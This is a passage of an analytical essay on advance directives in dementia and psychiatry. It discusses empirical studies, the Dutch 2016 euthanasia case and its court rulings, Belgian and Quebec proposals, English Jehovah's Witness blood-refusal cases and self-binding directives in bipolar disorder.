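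Participants who thought Robin was still her true self generally wanted her to have the treatment. The rest were divided, but they deferred to the directive more often than the first group. This is the reverse of what we would expect from the identity objection, which holds that a directive loses its authority when the patient has become someone else. Toomey suggests that people who still see the true Robin treat her as having changed her mind, while the others look for guidance from the woman she used to be. Wanting to save Robin might also make people more willing to say she is still herself.

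In an earlier study with broadly similar findings, Toomey (2021) surveyed 235 older Americans and interviewed 25. Nearly all thought the law should respect a later decision if it follows from the person's life story, rather than only if their mind is working well enough at the time.

Toomey, Lewis and colleagues, in *Advance Medical Decision-Making Differs Across First- and Third-Person Perspectives*, tested whether it matters who the patient is. Each of 1,445 American adults considered a stranger, their best friend or their own future self. The patient expressed one wish about treatment while competent and the opposite wish after developing Alzheimer's disease. Seventy-two per cent of participants would follow a later wish for treatment, much as in the Robin experiment, and 60 per cent would follow a later wish to refuse it.

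Participants in these majorities may have been judging how good the patient's life was, rather than putting the later self's wishes first on principle. The researchers described the patients who now wanted treatment as happy and those who now refused it as depressed. The study included no happy patient who refused treatment, so it can't separate the two explanations.

The difference between deciding for oneself and deciding for others is harder to explain by mood, because the descriptions of mood were the same. Where the patient had once refused treatment and now wanted it, 78 per cent of participants would treat a stranger and 77 per cent a friend, but only 59 per cent would want treatment themselves. Participants were also less likely to think that their own true self would survive (51 per cent) than that the stranger's would (75 per cent).

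*A qualitative study of true self judgments, epistemic access, and medical decision-making* examined participants' written explanations to find out why. The explanations supported the researchers' suspicion that people know their own true selves better than other people's. When participants decided for someone else, they more often relied on rules of thumb, such as presuming that whatever the patient now says is authentic. A woman who signs a directive like Margo's may therefore be more determined to have it followed than the relatives who must later decide whether to follow it.

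## A Dutch euthanasia case and the laws on advance requests

Dworkin invented Margo's directive, including the version that asked someone to kill her, but Dutch doctors sometimes receive real requests of that kind. Euthanasia, in which a doctor ends a patient's life at the patient's request, is still a crime in the Netherlands. Since 2002, however, the Euthanasia Act has exempted doctors who meet six requirements of due care and report what they did. Buijsen (2022) lists the requirements in *Mutatis mutandis … On Euthanasia and Advanced Dementia in the Netherlands*. The doctor must be satisfied that the request is voluntary and well considered, and that the patient is suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement. The doctor must also have explained the prognosis and agreed with the patient that no reasonable alternative remains. A second, independent doctor must see the patient and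 give a written opinion. Finally, the first doctor must carry out the euthanasia with due medical care.

These requirements assume that the patient can discuss them. But the Act also lets a doctor follow an advance request (a directive asking for euthanasia) if the patient wrote it while competent and can no longer express their will. The requirements then apply with the necessary changes (*mutatis mutandis*). Criminal courts first had to decide what those changes were after a doctor ended the life of a 74-year-old woman in a nursing home in The Hague on 22 April 2016.

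### What the woman wrote and said

Pijnakker (2022), in *In vertrouwen. Normatieve beschouwing over euthanasie, dementie en de schriftelijke wilsverklaring*, tells the woman's story. She had been forgetful since 2007, and doctors diagnosed Alzheimer's disease in 2012. Her mother had spent twelve years in an institution with dementia, and her brothers had developed it too. Soon after the diagnosis, she signed a standard request for euthanasia and added a paragraph in her own words, saying she wanted euthanasia while she was still somewhat competent but could no longer live at home with her husband. She firmly ruled out an institution for old people with dementia.

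In January 2015 she rewrote the paragraph. She still ruled out an institution, but now she wanted euthanasia "when I consider the time right for such", and the last sentence referred to euthanasia "at my request". She never revoked the first version. Her family doctor considered her competent when she wrote each version.

During her last year, she often said at home that she wanted to die, and soon added "but not now". At blood-pressure checks, she told her doctor that she wanted euthanasia if she ever had to enter a nursing home. When he asked how things were at that moment, she always said they were fine. Later she became less clear. In one conversation, the doctor asked whether she knew what euthanasia was, and she said it went too far for her. He explained that she might have to go into a nursing home, and she replied, "OK, maybe then." She never asked him to carry out euthanasia.

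She moved to a closed ward on 3 March 2016, and her husband asked the ward's doctor, Marinou Arends, to act on the directive. Arends observed the woman, talked with her at length and filmed her. The woman spent her days giving the other residents orders, and wept when they ignored her. At night she wandered looking for her husband, banged on doors and kicked the walls. Arends concluded that she was suffering for most of the day, with only a few tolerable hours. Buijsen notes that another doctor had found her cheerful and happy.

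The woman regularly told her carers that she wanted to die. But when Arends asked her, she several times answered something like "not now, it has not gotten that bad yet!" Arends thought she lived entirely in the present and was only expressing how she felt at that moment. Two independent doctors saw her and agreed that euthanasia would meet the legal requirements.

On the day of the euthanasia, Arends put a sedative, Dormicum, in the woman's coffee. Arends had discussed this with the family but not with the woman. The woman flinched when Arends inserted the drip, and she sat up while the first drug was running in. Her family helped hold her while Arends quickly gave the rest.

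### The case in the tribunals

Dutch doctors must report every case of euthanasia, and a regional review committee then decides whether they met the requirements. The committee found that Arends had not. It thought that the two versions of the directive contradicted each other, and that the second could mean the woman would still say for herself when the time had come. Because death is irreversible, the committee held, Arends should have chosen the more cautious reading. It also criticised the hidden sedative, which had deprived the woman of the chance to resist, and thought Arends should have stopped once the family had to hold her. But it accepted that Arends could reasonably believe the suffering was unbearable, since suffering need not be constant to be unbearable.

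The health inspectorate then brought a complaint before a regional disciplinary board, which reprimanded Arends. Arends had told the board that she would have gone ahead even if the woman had said she didn't want euthanasia, because the dementia made such statements meaningless. The board held that patients with dementia can still refuse euthanasia, and that Arends should at least have tried to discuss her plan with the woman. It didn't interpret the woman's movements, because it thought nobody could now establish what they meant. On appeal, the central disciplinary board agreed with most of this but reduced the reprimand to a warning, apparently because Arends had examined the patient thoroughly and consulted many colleagues.

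Prosecutors also charged Arends, with murder as the alternative charge, in the first criminal prosecution under the Act. They asked the District Court in The Hague to convict her without punishment, but in September 2019 the court found that she had acted with due care. It read the directive as a request for euthanasia in the nursing home. It reasoned that if the patient had wanted euthanasia only while she could choose the moment herself, the directive would merely have announced a later request. The court also found that Arends didn't have to ask the patient whether she still wanted to die, because a patient who can't form a will on the subject can't confirm a wish to die.

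The court's reading is open to question. People sometimes write documents that announce a later decision, and such a document could have helped this woman by showing her doctor that a request made in early dementia was not a sudden impulse. She had also changed the very words about who chooses the time, and Buijsen regrets that a court of appeal never examined why. But both versions mention the nursing home, she discussed it with her family doctor, and she knew from her mother's case what she was refusing. The directive fits both of the wishes she may have had, which are to avoid a nursing home under any circumstances, or to avoid one but also not have anyone end her life without her agreement.

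If the second reading is right, her directive left the decision to her later self. A doctor who overruled her "not now" would then be disregarding her earlier self as well, and precedent autonomy would not support going ahead with euthanasia.

The procurator general appealed both the criminal and the disciplinary case to the Supreme Court to clarify a point of law. Such an appeal has no legal consequences for the parties, according to the Supreme Court of the Netherlands' *Procurator General of the Supreme Court brings appeal in cassation* (2019). On 21 April 2020, the court upheld the District Court's reasoning and rejected the central disciplinary board's. It held that a request can be valid even if it needs some interpretation and contains some inconsistencies. In its view, the woman had clearly chosen the move to a nursing home as the moment for euthanasia, and not repeating the request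 while she still could didn't make it less explicit.

### What the Dutch Supreme Court requires

The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2020) confirmed in its summary of the two judgments that a doctor may follow a written request when advanced dementia has made the patient unable to express their will. The Regionale Toetsingscommissies Euthanasie's *Inlegvel EuthanasieCode 2018*, an insert that brings the review committees' code into line with the judgments, gives the details. Together, the two documents set out these main conditions.

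1. The patient wrote the request voluntarily and while competent.
2. The request asks for euthanasia in a situation where dementia has left the patient unable to express their will.
3. If the patient has no unbearable physical suffering, the request shows that they expected to find this situation itself unbearable, and that they want euthanasia for that reason.
4. The patient is now in the situation they described.
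5. The patient is suffering unbearably now, and has no prospect of improvement.
6. No reasonable alternative remains, in the light of both medical knowledge and what the patient wrote.

The court also expects the doctor to consult two independent doctors instead of the usual one. The doctor must interpret the request according to what the patient intended, and may use evidence besides its wording. For example, a daughter's memory of what her mother meant by "nursing home" could help clarify that phrase. But such evidence cannot replace the request itself if the patient never asked for euthanasia in advanced dementia.

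Most of the difficulty lies in how to treat a patient who later seems to object. Under the revised code, if she could still express her will when she objected, a contrary statement may count as withdrawing or changing the request, and the euthanasia then cannot take place. Once she has lost that ability, nothing she says or does can withdraw the request, but her words and behaviour may still show that she isn't in the state she had in mind or isn't suffering unbearably. The law firm VBK (2020) reads the judgment as requiring a doctor to conclude that she isn't in the state she had in mind if her clear statements or consistent behaviour don't fit the request.

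The rule about withdrawal is close to Dworkin's view that only a decision made with the same capacity can cancel an earlier one. The requirement of present suffering is closer to Dresser's concern with the patient's life now. Because of that requirement, Dutch law forbids euthanasia for a patient who is enjoying life, as Margo was, even if she signed a clear request. The woman in The Hague was in distress for much of the day, so her case doesn't test whether an earlier self may end a life that the later self enjoys.

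So "it has not gotten that bad yet" matters even if it couldn't withdraw the request, because it was about how bad things were, and the revised code lets such remarks count on that question. Arends could reasonably have given more weight to the weeping and the sleepless nights than to a few words, especially as the woman had little understanding of her illness. But a doctor who treats "not now" as a passing feeling has to treat "I want to die" the same way, since both were evidence of how the woman felt rather than decisions.

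The revised code also says that a doctor has no duty to ask about a patient's present wish to live or die. Where no meaningful conversation is possible, the doctor need not discuss when or how the euthanasia will happen, since doing so might only upset the patient. The doctor may give a sedative beforehand if there are signs that the patient could become agitated. This is humane if the patient fights every needle out of fear. But a sedated patient can't show by her behaviour that she would rather live, so the doctor needs to have looked for signs of that wish on earlier days. Arends had several weeks of observations to rely on.

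The woman's last movements are weak evidence either way. She had been sedated, the drip was painful, and she may not have understood what was happening. Pans (2022), in lecture slides on the case, asks whether she was resisting or merely startled. Pijnakker would leave that judgement to the doctor and suggests that her cognitive problems might explain the movement. But the committee's advice to stop didn't depend on the answer. Someone who has to hold a patient down doesn't yet know what the movement means, and stopping gives time to find out. Stopping would probably have meant another day of distress for the woman and a second attempt for her family to endure.

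Buijsen thinks the Supreme Court may have reached the right interpretation but failed to justify it. The Act applies when a patient can no longer express their will. Taken literally, that describes only someone in a deep coma, and this woman could still speak. The court relied on what members of parliament had said about dementia about twenty years earlier, and Buijsen objects that it never mentioned the right to life or the right to respect for private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The convention obliges states to protect vulnerable people who can't decide freely and with full understanding, but also to make people's right to choose how they die usable in practice. The objection is fair, but these duties conflict here, and a court that cited both would still have had to decide how much a few words from a confused patient should count against her directive.

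### How often doctors follow such requests

Doctors rarely face the problem in this form. According to Buijsen, Dutch review committees received 947 reports of euthanasia involving dementia from 2012 to 2019, and only 14 of these (1.5 per cent) rested on a written directive. In 2025 they received 499 such reports, and the patient was still competent in all but seven (1.4 per cent). That year the committees assessed 11 cases that rested on a written request. This number can differ from the seven because a committee may assess a case in a later year than the doctor reported it.

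Euthanasia involving dementia has become much more common, but nearly all of it still happens while patients can ask for themselves. The judgments made it safer for doctors to follow advance requests, but the Supreme Court said in its notice of the appeals that a doctor may always decline, even if a case meets every requirement. A patient who wants to be certain of euthanasia must therefore find a willing doctor and die while she is still competent, possibly months or years before her life becomes what she fears. The conflict between her earlier and later selves then never arises, because the later self never exists, but she also loses a life in which she might have become as contented as Margo.

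In Belgium, only 6 of the 4,486 cases of euthanasia in 2025 rested on an advance declaration, mainly because Belgian law gives such declarations a much narrower use than Dutch law does. Belga's *Committee advises to make euthanasia possible for people with advanced dementia* explains that a declaration applies only if the patient is irreversibly unconscious, and that everyone else must be competent when they ask. An unconscious patient can't say "not now", so the rule avoids the question that the Dutch courts had to answer. It also means that people who dread advanced dementia can get euthanasia only by asking early, while they are still competent.

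### Refusal in Quebec and Belgium

Quebec has allowed advance requests for medical aid in dying since October 2024. Staff there must respect a patient's refusal even if, while competent, she asked for help to die, but they may discount resistance that results from her illness. A refusal in Quebec can therefore be enough to stop the procedure, whereas a Dutch doctor treats it only as evidence of the patient's condition.

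The two kinds of behaviour can look the same. Suppose a man with dementia pushes away a nurse who has come to insert a drip. If he also pushes away everyone who tries to wash him or cut his nails, we learn little from the push about whether he wants to live. We learn more if he usually holds out his arm for a blood test. Carers who know a patient well can make such comparisons, but a doctor who meets him on the day can't. The comparison is also more useful for gestures than for words. The woman in The Hague gave a relevant answer to a question about dying more than once, so under Quebec's rule her "not now" would probably count as a refusal, though her sitting up during the procedure might not.

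However, if "caused by the illness" covered every objection the patient wouldn't have made had she stayed well, almost any objection would count as a symptom, since dementia explains why she no longer holds her earlier view. The rule protects the later self only if staff limit the exception to behaviour that has nothing to do with dying, such as a habit of striking out when anyone touches her.

BRF's *CD&V will Euthanasie-Gesetz für Demenzkranke ändern* reports that Belgium's justice minister, Annelies Verlinden, has proposed dropping the requirement that people with dementia be competent when they receive euthanasia, provided they wrote a declaration and planned their care early. According to the Brussels Times' *Belgian Christian Democrats ignite debate on euthenasia in advanced dementia cases* (2026), people could ask in advance to receive euthanasia if, for example, they stop recognising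 their own children. They would also have to consider palliative care and discuss their health, treatment and wishes over time with doctors and with relatives or another trusted person.

If the patient later says she doesn't want euthanasia, or shows signs of resisting it, doctors would not go ahead on the basis of the declaration, even if she had reached the stage she described in it and her relatives were sure she would have wanted to die. Doctors and other specialists would discuss the case again.

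The coalition parties disagree about this. Verlinden's Christian Democrats, the CD&V, want the patient's wishes at the time of the procedure to count. The socialist party Vooruit, which holds the health ministry, wants people who sign a declaration to be able to trust that others will respect it. Vooruit has a point, because a person who expects any show of resistance to stop the procedure may decide to die early rather than rely on a declaration. The CD&V's president, Sammy Mahdi, replies that no doctor would want to perform euthanasia on someone who seemed to be refusing it. The geriatrician Nele Van Den Noortgate cites surveys in which 80 per cent of doctors said they would not. If so, a firmer declaration might reassure the people who sign it without changing what most doctors do.

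The draft could also prevent a woman who struck out at every nurse from receiving the euthanasia she had asked for, while allowing it for one who had become passive, even though neither had any view about dying by then. Quebec's exception deals with this problem, but it leaves staff to decide which protests are genuine.

Belgian ministers had given themselves until December 2026 to agree (BRF, *Kernkabinett*). On 2 December, Verlinden presented the government with concrete proposals on euthanasia in dementia, along with proposals on abortion, surrogacy and confidential birth (Drimble, *Verlinden legt voorstellen op tafel in gevoelige dossiers, van abortus tot euthanasie*, 2026).

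### Directives about hand feeding

In the United States, some people sign directives asking carers to stop or limit hand-feeding once their dementia reaches a stage they describe. Whoever brings the meals then has to decide several times a day whether to feed the person by hand. Nobody has to give an injection, and there may be no single moment at which a doctor must decide.

If the patient turns her head away, her behaviour agrees with her directive, and carers can stop feeding her without overruling anyone. The conflict arises when she opens her mouth, though some patients may do this by reflex when something touches their lips. Carers can look for signs of more than a reflex, such as reaching for the food, preferring the custard to the potatoes, or stopping when she has had enough. A patient who does these things seems to want her meal, even if she can't understand that eating keeps her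 alive.

The two kinds of instruction then lead to different results. If she asked carers only to limit feeding, they can follow the directive by offering food, letting her eat what she enjoys, and not coaxing her when she loses interest. If she asked them to stop feeding her altogether, following the directive means withholding food she is eager to eat. Carers who keep feeding her set the directive aside for the sake of the person she is now.

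She could have written that carers should stop feeding her even if she opened her mouth. This would answer the objection that she hadn't foreseen it, much as Rupina's knowledge of dementia did, but it wouldn't relieve her hunger. In the Dutch case, Arends believed that she was ending the woman's suffering, whereas a carer who withholds food from someone who wants it may cause new suffering. Dworkin's arguments would still favour following the directive, even though carers would have to ignore her each time she reached for the spoon.

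## English patients whose faith or conduct changed after refusing blood

Dworkin imagined a Jehovah's Witness who signs a refusal of blood and later asks for it. English judges have ruled on the cases of two women who had signed such refusals. One had turned away from the faith while she was well. The other was still a Witness when she developed dementia, and she gave a doctor opposite answers about blood on the same afternoon.

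### The woman who meant to return to Islam

The first case, *HE v A Hospital NHS Trust*, came before Mr Justice Munby in 2003. The patient, AE, was a young woman with a congenital heart problem who had signed a standard form refusing blood while she was a Jehovah's Witness. She fell seriously ill, lost consciousness without having revoked the form in writing, and was very likely to die without a transfusion. According to *Questioning the validity of an advanced decision to refuse treatment*, her mother argued that the refusal still stood, while her father said that AE was engaged to a Muslim man, had committed herself to returning to Islam, and had not worshipped as a Witness for some months.

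AE's form refused blood in absolute and irrevocable terms. Munby held that nobody can make an advance directive irrevocable, calling the idea "a contradiction in terms" in a passage that Poole (2021) quotes in *Re PW*, the second of the two cases. A directive has force because it expresses the patient's self-determination, so she can't use one to give that self-determination away, any more than a free man can sign himself into slavery. As Ruck Keene summarises the judgment, the same rule voids any condition that restricts a patient's power to revoke, including a requirement to revoke in writing. A patient therefore can't do what the young Russian did and make revocation depend on a spouse's consent.

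Munby accepted that a directive becomes irrevocable in practice once the patient can neither make the decision nor express any wish about it, because nobody else can revoke it for her. Until she loses capacity, she can revoke it by saying so, even if she made it as a formal deed.

He found that AE had revoked her directive by rejecting the faith it was based on. According to her father, she had so far only promised to return to Islam, but the refusal's validity depended on whether she still held her old faith. This reasoning seems reasonable when a refusal makes sense only within one religion. It would be less safe if AE had also been afraid of infected blood, since she could have left the Witnesses and kept that fear.

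Munby said that anyone who claims an undisputed directive has lapsed must point to something that suggests it has, such as the patient's words or actions, or a loss of faith. AE's father could do that. Those relying on the directive then had to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it still applied, and any remaining doubt counted in favour of preserving life. Munby added that even if AE had not revoked the directive, there was considerable doubt about whether it still applied. The digest *HE v Hospital NHS Trust and Another* records that he allowed the doctors to give her blood if necessary.

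There is a good argument for resolving doubt this way. If doctors wrongly give blood, the patient survives and can tell them so, but if they wrongly withhold it, she dies for a belief she had abandoned. However, a convinced Witness may think a transfusion worse than death, so the rule isn't neutral between the two mistakes. It also makes a refusal easy to set aside. If a Witness had missed several months of meetings because of night shifts, her family might cite her absence as evidence that she no longer believed.

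### The clause on inconsistent conduct

The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* put these rules into statute. Section 25(2) lists three situations in which an advance decision is no longer valid.

1. The person withdrew it while they had capacity.
2. They later made a lasting power of attorney, a document appointing someone to decide for them, which gives that person authority over the same treatment.
3. They have "done anything else clearly inconsistent with the advance decision remaining his fixed decision".

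AE's rejection of her faith would now come under the third heading. The Act doesn't specify who has to prove that a decision is still valid. Ruck Keene thinks whoever raises the doubt should bear the burden first, which would protect a directive more than Munby did. He also points out that the highest courts have since rejected the idea that graver matters need stronger proof, so the ordinary civil standard, more likely than not, applies even when a life is at stake.

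A person needs capacity to withdraw a decision or to grant a power of attorney, but the third heading doesn't mention capacity. Ruck Keene sets out a narrow reading, in which the heading covers only what someone did while they still had the capacity to withdraw the decision. This reading would draw a clear line between the two selves and put into law Dworkin's principle that only a decision made with the same power can cancel the earlier one. It would also let a patient oblige her doctors to withhold treatment from her later self, even if that self begged for it.

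Munby had noted the difficulty in a 2003 footnote about patients in a "twilight" position, who can no longer make the decision but can still say what they want. He left open whether doctors should hold them to their directives. On a wider reading of the third heading, what such patients say and do can count.

Some people try to settle the matter in their directive. In *A Local Authority v E* (2012), a woman with extremely severe anorexia had written in hers that behaviour apparently contrary to it should not count as a change of decision. The judge didn't uphold the directive because the evidence that she had capacity when she signed it was too doubtful, but he said he would have treated that sentence as invalid anyway. For someone planning for dementia, such a sentence would be unnecessary on the narrow reading and ineffective on the wide one.

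*Re QQ* (2016) was the first case in which a judge commented on whether a patient's later words could undo an advance decision. The patient had made an advance decision about medication but had since said from time to time that she would accept treatment. The judge held that she had lacked capacity all along, so the decision was never valid. He added that if it had been valid, her recent and fleeting remarks would not have been enough by themselves to invalidate it.

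### Mrs W and the clean blood

In September 2021, Mrs W, who was eighty and had Alzheimer's disease, was in hospital with severe anaemia after bleeding from a stomach tumour. Her surgeon warned that another bleed could kill her at any moment. With blood and further treatment, she might live for five to ten years. On 17 September, the hospital learned that in 2001, as a Jehovah's Witness, she had signed an advance decision refusing blood "under any and all circumstances". Mr Justice Poole heard the case by telephone that night.

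Under its terms, the form would remain in force until she revoked it in writing, but Poole, following Munby, held that this condition was unenforceable. She had never withdrawn the decision, however, and she had kept attending Witness meetings, more recently by video, until shortly before these events. Nobody could therefore say that she had left the faith, as AE's father had said of AE.

The hospital trust relied on Mrs W's conduct, and Poole required it to prove that she had done something inconsistent with the decision. He read "done" in the clause to include things a person says. He read "clearly" to mean that arguable inconsistency is not enough, and "fixed" to mean that wavering may be enough, because someone who keeps changing her mind no longer has a fixed decision. He also adopted the wide reading and considered what Mrs W had done both before and after losing capacity.

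Two pieces of evidence came from before the hospital admission. In 2020, Mrs W gave her four children power of attorney over her health. She knew they were hostile to the Witnesses, yet she neither told them about the advance decision nor left any instruction about blood. The power did not cover life-sustaining treatment, but it would have let them consent to transfusions that were not life-sustaining, which the 2001 form also ruled out. In 2021, she found that a hospital had mistakenly put a do-not-resuscitate notice on her record. She had it removed but did not mention that she would still refuse blood.

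This evidence seems thin. Mrs W had not given her children the power to make this kind of decision, and she would have had good reason to withhold it if she still relied on her refusal. Poole allowed that their dislike of her religion might explain why she never mentioned the form. She may also have forgotten it, and on Franklin-Hall's account, forgetting a commitment is different from revising it. As for the notice, a patient can want doctors to restart her heart and still refuse blood. The Official Solicitor, who represented Mrs W, argued that none of her conduct was clearly inconsistent with the decision.

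Much therefore depended on what she said after losing capacity. At three o'clock on 17 September, a consultant geriatrician, Dr J, asked whether she would accept blood if it would save her life. "In that case I would have it, if it was clean blood," she said, explaining that she meant free from disease. He came back half an hour later. This time she refused, said that in that case she would die, and told him she had made her peace with Jehovah.

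Dr J at first thought that she probably had capacity to make the second statement, since she had given a clear reason and understood that she would die. If he had kept to that opinion and the judge had agreed, her refusal would have been binding without the form. By the time of the hearing, he believed that she had been reciting stock phrases, as some people with dementia do to hide that they can't follow a conversation, whereas her earlier answer had involved some real thought. Poole accepted this and gave more weight to the earlier answer. He added that even if the two answers counted equally, her decision could hardly be called still fixed.

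Dr J's explanation is plausible, but people often express sincere religious beliefs in set phrases, and a woman with a failing memory might keep both the phrase and the belief. Poole records that Mrs W had also refused blood when she spoke to the surgeon and to another geriatrician, but he doesn't discuss these refusals when he weighs the evidence. Her request for clean blood was also less of a break with the 2001 form than it sounds, because the form listed both her faith and the hazards of transfusion as reasons for refusing. At three o'clock, she was still concerned about the hazards but apparently no longer objected on religious grounds.

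Poole's use of the word "fixed" raises a more general difficulty. People with dementia often contradict themselves. If two contradictory answers are enough to show that a decision is no longer fixed, a symptom of the illness can undo a directive written in case of that illness. The remark in *Re QQ* about fleeting views suggests a stricter test, though Poole did not rely on the two answers alone.

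Because the advance decision was invalid, Poole had to decide what was in Mrs W's best interests. He concluded that her wish to live was stronger than any belief she still had about blood, and he authorised the transfusion.

Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Advance decisions, Jehovah's Witnesses and what does "doing something clearly inconsistent" with your ADRT mean?* defends his reading of the Act as legally and ethically right, and denies that he was looking for a way round a religious belief he disagreed with. But it warns that advance decisions may be more "brittle" than the people who sign them realise, and advises adding a statement of values that could guide a court if the refusal fails.

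### Changing one's mind after losing capacity

Courts allowed AE and Mrs W to be given blood despite their written refusals, but for different reasons. AE gave up her faith while she could still decide for herself, and the law follows her new decision, much as Ruth's friends might follow hers. The only dispute was about the evidence. Mrs W could no longer decide about blood, so she could not withdraw her refusal by anything she said in hospital, though on Poole's reading her words there could still help to make it invalid.

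When a refusal is invalid because the patient withdrew it or acted inconsistently with it, a court must consider her best interests and may still decide against treatment. Her best interests include her past and present wishes, so the earlier refusal can still influence the decision. In *Briggs v Briggs (No 2)* (2016), the judge said that a court in this position would have to take into account that it was removing the patient's right to decide for herself.

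The clause can only cancel a refusal. A patient without capacity can therefore help to defeat her own earlier refusal of treatment, but she can't make a new one that is binding. If Mrs W had signed nothing and had told Dr J that she would rather die than have blood, her words would have been only one consideration among several. This difference is easier to defend as a precaution in favour of life than as respect for the later self, who may want to refuse treatment as much as another patient wants to have it.

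Poole (2025) returned to the question in *Re AB*. AB, a man of 43, had been in a prolonged disorder of consciousness for a year after a cardiac arrest. A document he had apparently signed a month before the arrest refused life-sustaining treatment in such a condition. Poole repeated his earlier reading and said it would be troubling to disregard entirely a patient who had lost capacity but could still say that she didn't want to be bound by her earlier refusal. AB sometimes smiled when his fiancée or family were with him, but this didn't count against the document because he was incapable of any thought about it. Poole held that the refusal was valid and applied to AB's treatment, provided the document was genuine. AB's family disputed that it was, and Poole left the issue to a later hearing.

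No party in *Re AB* challenged this wide reading of the clause, and nobody seems to have argued for the narrow one in *Re PW*. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, has taken a similar view of advance consent to confinement in care. It thinks this consent should lapse if the person's actions clearly show that others should no longer rely on it. This supports the wide reading, but that reading still rests mainly on two decisions by the same judge, one of them made overnight.

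One could also reach the same result by arguing that the later self's change of heart is an unforeseen circumstance of the kind that makes a refusal lapse. Ruck Keene thinks this argument comes close to replacing the patient's autonomy with paternalism. It also would not help Rupina, because she knew when she signed that she might be happy with dementia.

Margo's case would probably depend on whether she had said anything about treatment or wanting to live. Unlike AB, she is conscious and has preferences, but enjoying her painting doesn't obviously express a view about antibiotics, so her contentment alone might not be clearly inconsistent with her directive. In McMahan's version, she says when asked that she wants to live, and a judge who followed Poole could give that answer real weight. An English doctor therefore has good reason to ask her, whereas the revised Dutch code imposes no duty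 to ask. Since one conversation might help decide whether she lives, the doctor would do well to ask more than once and record every answer.

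## Psychiatric directives that ask to be overruled in illness

Bipolar disorder causes episodes of mania, in which a person has relentless energy and few doubts or inhibitions, and typically episodes of depression too. Unlike people with advanced dementia, who do not recover, people with bipolar disorder usually recover from an episode, so they can judge how others treated them and leave instructions for the next one. Some write a self-binding directive, which asks doctors to treat them during a future episode even if they then object.

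*Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder* (Gergel and Owen, 2015) describes P, a 48-year-old former electrician who has had about twenty hospital admissions. When manic, he has challenged crack dealers and let strangers into his home, and in one episode he lost his car and everything in his flat, including the bed. His family notice the early signs and report them, but at that stage P resists treatment and seems to be in control. Doctors usually decide he hasn't reached the threshold for compulsory treatment, and by the time he does, the damage is severe.

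When he is well, P asks his doctors to act sooner. He lists the signs that should prompt an assessment: fast speech, irritability, grandiosity, "bible-bashing", going travelling, and talking about philosophical questions. He wants them to admit him under section 3 of the Mental Health Act 1983, which initially allows up to six months of compulsory treatment, "even if I seem to still have some control". He hates section 3 and expects the admission to be harrowing. He also knows that, when ill, he will believe he is well and everyone else is wrong about the diagnosis. In England, his doctors can take the request into account, but they can't detain him because of the request alone.

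People also call such a directive a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his sailors tie him to the mast so he could hear the Sirens' song and told them to ignore him when he begged for release.

### Preferences that change and change back

P's wishes follow the pattern of temptation. The full rankings in Pettigrew's social media example show why temptation is hard to resist.

| Time | Best | Middle | Worst |
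|---|---|---|---|
| 1:00, before logging on | Five minutes online | No time online | Thirty minutes online |
| 1:05, if he has logged on | Thirty minutes online | Five minutes online | No time online |
| 1:31, after logging off | Five minutes online | No time online | Thirty minutes online |

If he does what he most wants at each moment, he logs on at one o'clock, stays for thirty minutes, and ends up with the outcome he ranks last both before and after.

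One remedy is sophisticated choice, which means predicting your own later choices and allowing for them. At one o'clock he can foresee that if he logs on he will stay for thirty minutes, so he stays off. This avoids the worst outcome but also gives up the best, which is five minutes online. He can get those five minutes by binding himself, for example by installing an app at 12:59 that will log him off after five minutes, at whatever cost or trouble the app involves. Resolute choice would give him the five minutes without an app. He would decide at one o'clock to log off at 1:05 and then do it, which is difficult because he would have to act against what he most wants at 1:05.

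For P, sophisticated choice would mean avoiding whatever might set off an episode, such as lost sleep, overwork or alcohol. He can do some of this, but nobody can avoid every illness and source of stress. Resolve is unlikely to help much once mania has begun. *Ulysses looks back* (Stephenson, Scholten and colleagues, 2026) describes a woman it calls Jessica, who has bipolar disorder and wrote a self-binding directive. When asked how she might see the directive if she became manic again, she answered that "your unwell self can't even compute what's in the plan".

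That leaves binding, which is far harder on P than an app would be, since he may spend weeks in hospital against his will. A directive is also less reliable, because other people have to decide whether P's episode has begun and may have to use force, whereas the app logs its owner off at a fixed time.

### What people with bipolar disorder think

Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analysed a survey that the charity Bipolar UK sent to its mailing list in 2017. The charity asked whether others should respect a person's advance care plan even if the person no longer agrees with it during an episode of illness. Of the 932 respondents who reported a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, 77 per cent thought this was a good idea, 13 per cent were neutral and 10 per cent were against it.

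Of the 565 people who gave usable written reasons, 463 were in favour of such directives. Among these supporters, 89 per cent said that illness distorts their thinking. One wanted to die only when depressed, and thought it would be unfair if staff gave up treatment because of a refusal made in that state. Another wrote, "I don't want anyone to listen to me when I am unwell". Fewer mentioned practical benefits, such as a lower risk of suicide, or said that a directive would give them back some power.

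Half of the 65 opponents had practical worries, such as that they might change their minds while well and forget to update the plan. Twenty-six believed their thinking during illness could still be valid. One opponent enjoyed mania, felt productive in it, and said that depression had caused far more destruction. This person expected psychiatrists to press for treatment of both. Others opposed binding because they trusted doctors to respond to what they saw at the time and didn't want an old document to get in the way.

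The survey is weak evidence of how common these views are. Only about 6 per cent of the people on the mailing list completed it, and people interested in advance planning were probably more likely to reply. Most respondents were white British women, and many had degrees. The question also didn't mention force, so someone whose plan was a request to stay at home could have answered yes. But the support doesn't seem to come from inexperience of compulsory treatment, since 36 per cent of the supporters who gave reasons had been detained, compared with 25 per cent of the opponents.

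Most respondents were presumably well when they answered, so the survey shows what people think when well about being overruled when ill. A larger sample wouldn't solve this problem. Researchers would have to ask people during an episode to learn what they think then, and the supporters have already said that those answers shouldn't count.

### Pilots and a trial

Many people who like the idea of an advance document never write one. *Preparing for Mental Health Act reform* (Stephenson, Gergel and colleagues, 2022) describes a pilot in south London that offered 36 people with bipolar disorder help in writing a crisis document, in which they could request compulsory treatment in advance. Twenty-three accepted the offer, 17 drafted a document and 13 completed one. Drafting with a supporter took 38 minutes on average, and a meeting with clinicians and relatives took another 78. These numbers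 show that such documents are practical to write, but not how many people want to request compulsory treatment in advance.

Jessica took part in the same project and had a document in place when she relapsed. *Ulysses looks back* concludes that her experience supports self-binding directives as a way to increase autonomy. It is the first case report of its kind, but one case can't show how often directives go wrong, especially since Jessica was keen to make her story public.

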